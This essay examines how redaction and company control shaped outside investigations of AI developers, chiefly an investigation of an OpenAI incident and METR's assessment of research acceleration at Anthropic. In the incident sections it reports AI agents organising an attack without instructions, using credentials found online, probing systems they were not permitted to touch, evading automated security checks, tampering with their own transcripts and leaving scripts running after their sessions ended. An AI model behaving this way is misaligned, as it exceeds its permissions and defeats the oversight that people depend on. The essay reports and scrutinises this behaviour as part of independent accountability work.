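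No company could block the joint report, so in that respect the companies had less power than Anthropic had over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. But each could secretly leave the pilot and keep its own evidence out of the report entirely, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues told readers about Anthropic's veto. The public knows that four companies completed the pilot but cannot tell whether a fifth began it and left. The option to leave also gave every participant some leverage over redactions, since METR had to consider whether pushing too hard would make a company withdraw.

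METR said that its wish to keep good working relationships with the companies influenced both its decision to offer a silent exit and its "relatively high bar" for challenging redactions. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note in the text. METR defended the pilot as a first step and said it was not designed to provide robust accountability.

A silent exit is easier to justify in a survey of several companies than in an incident investigation. If one company leaves a survey, the investigators can still report on the others, and a company may agree to try a new procedure only because it can withdraw. An incident investigation usually concerns one company. If that company could leave silently, it could in effect veto the investigation, and the public might never learn that the investigation had started.

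### METR's terms since October 2026

METR published its current principles for these engagements in October 2026 in *Our approach to working with AI companies*. The assessment of AI research acceleration and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), both about Anthropic and published on 5 November, show the approach in use. In both cases Anthropic could redact any non-public information, as OpenAI could in July. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

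The second part is an important addition because, in July, the only guarantee Wijk and colleagues describe was that they could explain their scope and terms. Under the October approach, a company that removes essential evidence knows that the investigators can tell readers so, which makes the redaction more damaging to its reputation without exposing the secret. Readers still can't see the evidence, and Anthropic was still willing to remove most of what METR had found most informative.

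The October terms also left METR room to disagree with Anthropic. In its review, METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact facts from the review, but it did not redact this judgement.

春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analyses under the new arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both reports are correct, but either one alone would give a misleading picture of METR's freedom.

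Anthropic held its veto over the review that involved less access, so its cases don't fit the idea that companies show investigators more in return for more power to redact. Jurkovic and colleagues had made their arrangements before Anthropic announced its new approach on 15 October, and they expected different terms in future. Outside pressure probably explains the change better than such an exchange does. Anthropic had publicly committed in September to stronger independent assessment, and had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

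OpenAI has moved in the same direction, though not far enough for its critics. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, and a Transluce team will spend six weeks there studying OpenAI's internal tests of its models' behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Both periods are far longer than the six days of the Hugging Face inquiry. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential OpenAI's agreement that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access for outside researchers, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

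OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before outside assessors publish them, in principles for assessors that it released in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding about how a model reasons, particularly if the company plans to release a related model during the delay. An agreement could set a fixed maximum delay, with a shorter one for findings that wouldn't help attackers.

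All of these are planned assessments, which allow more time for negotiation than an incident does, but they could still improve incident investigations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that outside assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating concerns. If outside assessors were already working in a company when an incident occurred, they would know its systems and staff, and could have agreed redaction terms before either side knew what the company would want to withhold.

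### Was the investigation independent?

Critics of the METR–Redwood report have objected mainly to the conditions the investigators worked under. Jackson and Ford describe the three investigators as among the most respected people in their field and credit OpenAI for inviting them, but they object that a company with strong personal and financial incentives chose the investigators, decided what they saw and will decide what to do about the findings. Others went further and argued that a report the company can redact is not independent in any ordinary sense, and that OpenAI gained good publicity from outside scrutiny without really submitting to it.

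Much of this is correct. OpenAI issued the invitation, set the dates, selected the data and could remove almost anything from the text. The charge that it dictated the terms is less fair about the questions, because METR had proposed close equivalents of six of the seven. The charge also fits poorly with the later visits. The investigators complained twice that their data had gaps, and each time OpenAI invited them back and gave them more. The original plan allowed OpenAI to end the inquiry on 31 July, and a company mainly interested in good publicity could have done so.

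The complaint about credit is strongest when people treat the report as an assessment of OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, both of which were out of scope. OpenAI can fairly take credit for letting outsiders study its agents' behaviour in detail.

The investigators found OpenAI "very forthcoming" and think the inquiry sets a strong precedent. But they also write that they were aware while working that their report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

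That admission is useful, but it does not tell readers which passages were affected. METR says that in its earlier pilot it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. If Wijk and colleagues made similar choices, their report would be accurate but would omit some criticism. Readers could then put a fair amount of trust in its account of the agents, but should read little into the absence of complaints about OpenAI. The report also includes findings that a company would be unlikely to advertise, such as hundreds of its agents organising an attack without instructions, although Hugging Face and OpenAI had already made the basic facts public.

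Whether METR as an organisation is independent depends on the standard. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence as holding no equity in the evaluated company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence because it is funded by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. In that respect it compares well with financial auditors, whose clients pay them. Its operational independence is more doubtful, because it uses significant amounts of free tokens from the companies and can study their unreleased models only with their permission.

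Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR would fail the rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with close personal ties to the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges was writing about Anthropic, but the disclosure covers AI companies in general. Such ties create a real risk of leniency, but their existence does not show that they changed any finding in the Hugging Face report. Finding investigators without them would also be hard at present, because most people who can interpret a thousand agent transcripts belong to the same small profession.

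Gyges's other argument, that METR has no authority a company cannot revoke, is harder to answer. Even investigators with no friends in the industry would know that a company offended by one report might not invite them back. Cotra, one of the three investigators, largely agrees with the critics about this. Jackson and Ford quote her view that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily. A month after the report came out, she argued in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on "opaque judgment".

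## How a draft becomes a redacted report: the Hugging Face investigation

### Six drafts in three weeks

The investigators began writing before they had seen most of the evidence. On 29 July they had about 80 transcripts and a reconstruction of the message board with about 150,000 entries. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on 31 July, the full set of 1.2 million board entries. The visit ended at ten that night, which left them hardly any time to study the full set.

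They had written part of a draft in the building. The next morning OpenAI sent it to their own accounts, along with supporting material they had collected, and they spent the day editing it elsewhere. Over the following three weeks, Wijk and colleagues sent OpenAI six drafts:

| Draft sent | Evidence behind it | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | About 285 transcripts, with little time to study them | Feedback on 2 August |
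| 2 August | The same transcripts | An invitation to return on 5 and 6 August |
| 7 August | The same transcripts, after two more days of analysis | Feedback and redactions on 12 August, with a second invitation |
| 13 August | The same transcripts | Agreement on 14 August to supply most of the data they wanted |
| 19 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Feedback and redactions on 20 August |
| 21 August | The same 1,300 | Redactions and final edits on 24 August |

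In the draft of 1 August, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together or how much was missing. OpenAI invited them back to clear this up. On 3 August, before returning, they sent a detailed proposal for broader datasets. They made it optional because they were willing to continue with the data they had, as long as the report clearly described the limits. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data and explained that assembling everything they had asked for would take substantial extra time.

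During the second visit, the investigators learned to trace messages on the board to the agents that had written them, so they could estimate how much of the activity related to the attack was missing from their transcripts. They warned in the 7 August draft that the transcripts held only a minority of it. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%. By the time it reported this result on 12 August, it had collected a more complete set of transcripts and wanted the investigators to come and analyse it.

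When investigators admit that evidence is missing, the company can either supply it or publish a visibly incomplete report. The general warning of 1 August got the investigators more time but not a broader set of transcripts. After they measured the gap, they received more than four times as many transcripts. The measurement probably helped, because a company will find it harder to accept a published statement that outsiders saw less than a third of the relevant activity than a remark about uncertainty. But OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation and may have gathered the transcripts for that purpose anyway. It could also have redacted the estimate, which was non-public information, but the published report includes it.

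The last changes to the text recorded in the investigators' timeline are OpenAI's redactions and edits of 24 August. The report was published within two days, which left little time to contest them.

On 26 August, OpenAI announced both reports in a post that called the outsiders' work an independent investigation. OpenAI had seen six drafts of the outsiders' report, but the outsiders had no chance to respond to OpenAI's findings or resolve discrepancies. For example, both reports describe an agent that found Hugging Face credentials on the internet on 10 July and posted them to the board. Wijk and colleagues write that the agent found two working credentials, while OpenAI reports 14. The figures may count different things, but neither report explains the difference.

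### What the extra evidence changed

Several of the report's best-known findings depend on the third visit, on 15 and 16 August. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack comes from a search of the full set of transcripts, and could not have been made from 285 transcripts. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With the larger set, they could trace almost any message to its author, and so work out who had assigned work to whom and in what order the joint projects had developed. They also became more confident that each name on the board usually belonged to a single agent. Until then, they could not rule out that several agents were sharing a name, and that an apparent leader was actually more than one agent.

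The last visit also revealed that agents had altered some of the records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If OpenAI had published the 13 August draft, readers would have had no reason to doubt the transcripts' accuracy.

The investigators produced all the graphs and most of the analysis in the published report from the full set, but some older material remains because they did not have time to repeat everything. Their examples of agents evading automated security checks come from the 285 transcripts of the second visit, which OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion. For the finding that agents often knew they were doing something unintended, the investigators searched between 10 and 30 of those 285. Because of how OpenAI selected them, these transcripts do not represent all the agents on the board. Footnotes mark much of the older work, so a careful reader can separate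 it from the rest.

Other gaps arose because the investigators did much of the writing away from OpenAI's offices, where they could not check the transcripts. After leaving, they added an episode in which an agent decides to ruin its own chances so that the others can learn from an experiment, but they could not confirm that the agent went through with it. They also lost track of which agent had written one of the passages they paraphrase, and they no longer remember some of the searches they ran on the first visit. OpenAI's redactions caused none of these gaps, and a few more hours with the data at the end of August would probably have fixed most of them.

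### A limit of thirty quotations

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators chose which 30 to keep.

Limiting the number of quotations is an odd way to protect a secret, because it removes harmless passages when the company could remove only the sensitive ones. The limit can hardly be meant to prevent distillation, since the quotations contain so few words. A competitor might learn something from an unreleased model's reasoning style, but thirty passages would show that style about as well as a hundred. OpenAI may have had a better reason, but the report doesn't include one.

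The limit did not apply to the messages agents posted on the board, and the investigators reproduce dozens of these, some with small cuts. The public record therefore contains much more of what the agents told one another than of what they were thinking. The two can differ, since an agent trying to persuade another to sacrifice itself has a reason to exaggerate the benefits.

Readers mainly lose the agents' own wording, but they also lose the means to judge how typical the quotations are. The investigators kept the passages they considered most important, so the thirty quotations are not a representative sample. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, asked how common emotional language was in the material and whether the published passages were typical. One of the investigators replied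 that excitement seemed common, but that they had been more likely to look at moments when agents made large advances and had not studied the question systematically. The quotations can show that agents sometimes reasoned in a certain way, but readers have to rely on the investigators' counts to know how often.

### Paraphrase

The investigators paraphrased many of the passages they could not quote. They put each paraphrase in curly braces and, within it, used angle brackets to mark words whose original meaning they were unsure of. For example, they paraphrased one agent's thought on finding traces of other agents as "{The fetched paths of other users are in the cache. This is important.}"

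The notation marks paraphrases openly, but a paraphrase loses tone and may add meaning. Where an agent expressed delight, the investigators often wrote only "[Excitement]". One of the raw quotations is "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". If the investigators had replaced it with "[Excitement]", a reader could not have told whether the agent was mildly pleased or ecstatic.

The report appears to paraphrase one passage twice, with different wording. In the passage, an agent is about to leave a script running that will send information to the others after its own run has ended. In one version, its peers may notice the evidence through a "periodic check", and in the other through an "automated check". Both phrases are in angle brackets, which means the investigators were unsure of them. Both versions also describe the act as altruistic, but without angle brackets. That word matters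 because the investigators conclude that many agents helped their peers at some disadvantage to themselves. The agent may well have used the word, since it appears in both versions. But it may have written only that the script would help others and not itself, and the investigators may have added the moral description. Readers would need the raw text to know which happened.

The investigators left out one passage, which they had described as an agent wondering whether a method of cheating would work. It was not among the thirty quotations, and they were so unsure how to read the agent's reasoning that a paraphrase would have suggested a precision they didn't have. With more room for quotations, they could have printed it and let readers interpret it themselves. The limit on quotations therefore does the most harm with ambiguous passages, where readers most need the original words.

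### Masked quantities

The report calls one of its most important agents PHASEONE[big]. The investigators explain that they replaced the second part of its name with "[big]" for intellectual property reasons. Several other agents' names contain the same "[big]". The replaced text was probably a figure for the agent's budget, meaning the amount of work it could do before its run ended. The agent announced on the board that it had a large budget, and the investigators mask budgets in other messages with terms such as "[small budget]" and "[large budget]".

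This method shows which quantities are larger but hides the amounts. Readers can tell that PHASEONE[big] had much more budget left than the agent whose work it took over, which helps explain why it became a coordinator, but not whether it had twice as much or a hundred times as much.

Removing the magnitude matters more for the claim that agents made sacrifices for the group. An agent called EARLY[big] agreed to end its run early for an experiment, although it still had what the investigators call a very large budget. It also believed its chances of success were already poor. How remarkable its decision was depends partly on how much work it gave up, a figure OpenAI removed.

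OpenAI also removed figures for the length of the transcripts and details of the test runs, leaving phrases such as "many millions of tokens" and "at least tens of thousands" of runs. These phrases convey the scale of the incident. OpenAI reports that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work, and that some had budgets far beyond those available in its public products. Another developer deciding how long agents can safely work unsupervised can learn from this that longer runs carry more risk, but not at what length the risk became serious.

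### Resets, missing methods and undisclosed rounding

Each agent worked in a container, an isolated software environment. Containers sometimes crashed and restarted from an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the agent's transcript and its memory of that period. The agents studied these resets and tried to predict and trigger them. OpenAI removed information about how often resets happened, how they worked and how agents studied them. The investigators do not think this material was important for understanding the incident.

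The investigators also estimated how much of the record the resets had destroyed, but redactions prevent readers from fully checking the result. They began with the resets whose length they could estimate fairly confidently, using a method that is redacted. They then assumed that the other resets lasted about as long, and calculated that agents had lost 7.5% of their running time after finding the board. They considered this too high, for reasons that are also redacted, and settled on 3 to 4%.

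Nobody outside the investigation can repeat this calculation or judge whether the investigators were right to halve the result. The redaction does little harm here, because the investigators found the estimate consistent with their separate work on tracing messages, and even a loss of 7.5% would not change the main findings. It would be much more serious if a conclusion depended on the exact figure, for example if a company had promised to preserve 95% of its records.

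For a chart of the resets, OpenAI redacted the absolute counts and the details of the method. The investigators also warn that they "may have rounded these counts in some way" that they deliberately do not describe. If readers knew that a count was rounded to the nearest ten, they would know it was off by at most five, but without the rule they cannot tell how large the error might be. The chart still shows that resets came in waves, with an early one late on 9 July and two larger ones on the night of 10 July. It cannot support a claim that one wave was, say, 20% larger than another.

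The investigators presumably kept the rounding rule secret because a reader who knew it might be able to narrow down the original counts. But they could have given a maximum error without revealing the rule. They did something similar for the times of agents' actions, which they had to reconstruct because the transcripts recorded only when each run started and ended. Part of that method is redacted too, but they published a test of its accuracy. They hid about 139,000 known times one by one, estimated each from its neighbours, and found a median error of about 12 seconds. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster together, and the investigators warn that some estimates could be hours off. They gave no comparable estimate of the error for the resets.

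### How the main model was trained

According to a note in brackets, OpenAI redacted some context about how the research model behind most of the attack "was trained and used". The remaining information is mostly negative: the model was not meant for release, had not had its safety training left out to make it purely helpful, and was not built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. This redaction may matter more than any missing number because it removes information about possible causes. Readers can learn in detail what the agents did, but little about why this model was so ready to do it.

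OpenAI's own report, published the same day, supplies some of the missing detail. It describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities. The agents that set up the July message board came from a model trained while an earlier board and unintended internet access existed, which could help explain why they started using the new board so quickly. OpenAI also found that, in one of the training runs behind the model, agents increasingly probed parts of the computer system they were not supposed to touch. In one training task, an agent gave itself full control of a machine to change the time shown on a social media post. It was rewarded for this, which made similar behaviour more likely.

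It is unclear whether any of this is what OpenAI removed from the outside investigators' report. If so, the redaction served no purpose by the day of publication, and the investigators could have restored the text if OpenAI had shown them its own draft. Otherwise, the public still lacks information about the model that the investigators thought worth including.

A company can also leave things out of its own report without marking them. OpenAI labels its chart of the probing behaviour as covering "some part of training" for one run that contributed to the model. Readers cannot tell which part, or whether the other runs showed the same trend. In the outsiders' report, they can at least see from a bracket that something about the training is missing.

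### Names of other organisations

The agents used passwords and accounts belonging to several outside services. The investigators replace some names with descriptions such as "redacted cloud compute service" and mask the name of a Hugging Face account. OpenAI's report calls one affected company "Organization 1".

There are good reasons to leave a service unnamed. A service whose customer had left a password on the public internet may have done nothing wrong, but naming it could suggest that its systems were insecure. Naming a company can also require explanation. Both reports name the cloud company Modal, which hosted a customer's environment that agents broke into, and both add that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised.

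Readers cannot tell whether two masked descriptions refer to the same company, so they lose some sense of how widely the incident spread. Journalists also cannot ask a masked company what it noticed. Describing the type of service reduces the loss, since most readers can understand the agents' actions without knowing whose cloud they used.

The investigators also leave out some of the search terms they used to find the early set of transcripts, because these would identify services not yet publicly linked to the incident. Outsiders therefore cannot fully judge how those terms might have skewed the early findings. This matters less for the final report, because the investigators describe the later search in full.

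Some names may be missing for reasons other than redaction, though readers who know that a report has been redacted can easily mistake an omission for a redaction. In the same LessWrong discussion, a reader asked for the name of an agent that had refused to take part in the attack, so that people could honour it. The investigators mark where an account name was removed from that agent's reasoning, but they don't name the agent. They may have left its name out for brevity or lost track of it, as they did with another agent.

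### Edits that leave no mark

OpenAI also gave feedback that went beyond redactions. In response, Wijk and colleagues made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report. They disclose this in one sentence of the introduction but do not identify the passages they changed.

The investigators could not refuse OpenAI's redactions, but by their account the agreement gave OpenAI no such power over tone or structure, so they could reject its editorial suggestions. Such edits can change how much attention a fact receives without removing it, as a redaction would. The statement about redactions on the report's first page does not cover these edits.

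Many edits must have improved the report, because OpenAI's staff knew the company's systems far better than the three visiting investigators did, and a draft written in a day was bound to contain mistakes. Comments on clarity are also usually harmless. Changes to emphasis are harder to assess. For example, the report puts the 20% estimate of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts in the main text and the looser 50% estimate in a footnote. That arrangement is sound, but readers can't tell whether the investigators chose it themselves or moved the 50% figure out of the main text at OpenAI's suggestion.

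The name of the main model shows how a company's language can shape a report even when the investigators disclose where it came from. They call it the "highly-persistent internal model" throughout and note once, in a footnote, that this is OpenAI's term. Persistence is usually a good quality in a worker. A name that referred to the model's readiness to break rules would have been just as accurate but left a different impression over 91 pages. There is no sign that OpenAI asked for the term in its feedback, and the investigators may have just adopted the name they heard at the company.

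The investigators could refuse editorial suggestions, but they had reasons to be accommodating. They were negotiating redactions with OpenAI in the same rounds, were asking it for data until mid-August, and had future invitations in mind. If they gave way on anything, it was probably tone, where a concession would have seemed minor.

The published text suggests that the investigators did not concede much. They describe one agent's behaviour as "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive". They also warn that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling at the time, made frequent errors in their analysis, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and might have lied to them. A company with full control over the tone would probably have softened these passages. Comparing the draft of 19 August with the published report would show what the last rounds of feedback changed, but only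 OpenAI and the investigators have that draft.

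## When most of the evidence is withheld: METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It was a risk assessment rather than an incident investigation, because METR was studying a danger that might be building up and no particular event had prompted the work. It is the clearest published case of outside investigators releasing their conclusions without most of their evidence. Readers of an incident report that a company had redacted as heavily would be in the same position.

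AI systems that help build their successors could shorten the time between generations, leaving people less time to check each one. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR asked whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

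According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train a model). They also saw measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

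This was far more time than the six days Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI, and METR could ask Anthropic's researchers what the numbers meant. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's records of their performance.

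Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so the change does not suggest that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But it removed that question from the assessment, and readers know about the change only because METR disclosed it.

METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. This disclosure matters more in a heavily redacted report because readers cannot check the evidence themselves and must decide how much to trust the people who saw it.

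### What Anthropic removed

METR opens its report with a summary of the redactions. METR could freely share its "highest-level conclusions about risk", but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. This is different from the share of the text that Anthropic cut, since a report could keep nearly all its pages and still lose the few figures that had persuaded its authors.

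METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says this table and notes elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, so readers at least know roughly where evidence is missing.

The evidence METR could discuss includes the trend in benchmark scores, some of what researchers said in interviews and the results of informal staff polls. Bot Mutiny lists what the table marks as withheld: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

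Estimates of algorithmic progress are probably the most serious omission. Algorithmic progress means finding better methods, so that the same computing power produces a more capable model. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which leaves better methods as the obvious explanation. The estimates could show directly whether and when Anthropic's methods started improving faster.

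The material on bottlenecks concerns the future. A shortage of computing power or data could stop the acceleration even if AI kept making researchers more productive. METR reported no bottleneck that was holding Anthropic back, but readers cannot see which candidates it considered or how close any of them came. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this redaction unfortunate, though he accepts that heavy redaction may have been the price of getting a report at all. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

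Mowshowitz also infers that METR published only the part of its argument it was allowed to, and that the full argument is stronger. This may be true, but "most informative" does not mean "most favourable to the conclusion". METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Seeing that evidence might therefore not make readers more certain.

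### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those that a computer program or a language model can grade.

The published support comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI designed the original. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

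| Estimate | Recent growth as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, which also draws on redacted evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Readers can check some of this themselves. METR describes the result as nearly two years' worth of earlier progress in one year, which matches a rate 1.9 times the old one. Anyone with the scores can also fit trend lines and see how much the result depends on which models they include. Mowshowitz notes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change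 more plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can run them, so readers can't verify the scores that matter most to the calculation.

The confidence interval is also narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly anything had changed, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

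METR offers two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. Because its best models now score close to full marks on many benchmarks, those tests have become worse at measuring further improvement.

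The published figures therefore give fairly good support for the claim that Anthropic's progress sped up, but much weaker support for the claim that it doubled. A factor of 2 lies well inside the range, but so does 1.4. METR had further reasons for settling on 2, which readers have to take on trust. News coverage can easily confuse the published figures with METR's conclusion. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) gave 1.9 as METR's conclusion, although that figure came from one benchmark analysis and the conclusion rests on more than that.

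### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80% of it. On a simple reading, if the rate doubled, AI raised it from 1 to 1.8 and other factors raised it from 1.8 to 2. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

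Readers have to take this finding almost entirely on METR's word. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted the reasons for the finding. She took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report, so she had to rely on her METR colleagues on this point, as any other reader would.

The unredacted evidence is mixed. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. A reader with only these remarks might reasonably put AI's contribution at 30% or at 80%.

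METR is more confident in ruling out training compute as the cause, but readers cannot check this either. They would need to know how much compute Anthropic used for each model, and Anthropic names compute and training information as examples of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. This claim is still easier to accept on trust than the 80% figure, because someone with the records can see whether compute grew faster, whereas dividing the credit between AI and new staff takes considerable judgement.

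Outsiders have tried to make up for the missing evidence with their own calculations. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that each line was as good as before and applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Higher researcher productivity also does not necessarily speed up model improvement by the same factor, because experiments still need computing power.

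Cotra works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much more research labour it would require. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. If only the methods sped up, they would have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of improvement, and Cotra settles on 2 to 3 times. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In her simple model, output grows with the square root of each, so speeding up discovery 2 to 3 times through labour alone takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises the figure to roughly 10 because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster.

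Anthropic's staff said in the informal polls that their most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which Cotra notes fits her calculation well. But staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, METR treated the answers as very loose evidence, and Cotra accepts that the true figure could be much higher or lower than 10. Her calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can show that the claim is consistent with what staff report, but it cannot replace the missing evidence for it.

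### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's companion review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report provides a rare chance to compare a company's public wording with its private wording. The public report said that, as of 15 July, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed this to investors as meaning that the work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

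The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

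The public sentence was true as a statement of Anthropic's best guess, but it told readers only that the figure was below 2. It would have been equally accurate if the figure had been 1.2 instead of 1.97. It also left out the company's doubt about whether the limit held. Readers needed both the figure and the doubt to judge the claim, because even a small error in an estimate of 1.97 could mean the true value was above 2.

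The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's own safety policy uses it. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July, the company reaches a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress" when overall progress is running, or is about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. "Not yet by a factor of 2" therefore suggested that Anthropic was still below its own threshold, and did not disclose that it might already have crossed it. In early November, in a filing for its planned public share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

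METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, but agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It had taken a similar position on Anthropic's February report, accepting the company's conclusion but finding the published evidence for it inadequate (METR, 2026).

It is hard to see how the missing words could have helped a competitor, since they describe no technical method, only the company's degree of confidence in an estimate. Anthropic could have redacted them from METR's review as non-public information but did not, which counts against the idea that it was determined to hide them. The sentence may have lost its qualifications when someone shortened it. Readers in August were still worse informed than they needed to be, and they would probably never have learned of the omission if an outsider had not read both versions.

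### Anthropic's reasons and the cost to readers

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, made the same argument on X and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

This reason fits most of what is missing. A rival that knew which parts of Anthropic's research had gained most from AI would know where to spend its own money, so the secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead. Anthropic can also defend the secrecy on safety grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow how fast it improves its models, and publishing instructions for going faster would work against that.

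METR recorded this explanation without endorsing it. It wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so this mild wording may understate its dissatisfaction.

Relying on expert judgement is riskier in this field than in an established one. Cotra had pointed out in September that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify. Measuring how much AI speeds up research presents the same difficulty. An auditor who withholds the accounts has still applied rules that other auditors know, but METR had to devise much of its own approach, and people who saw the same evidence disagreed about what it meant.

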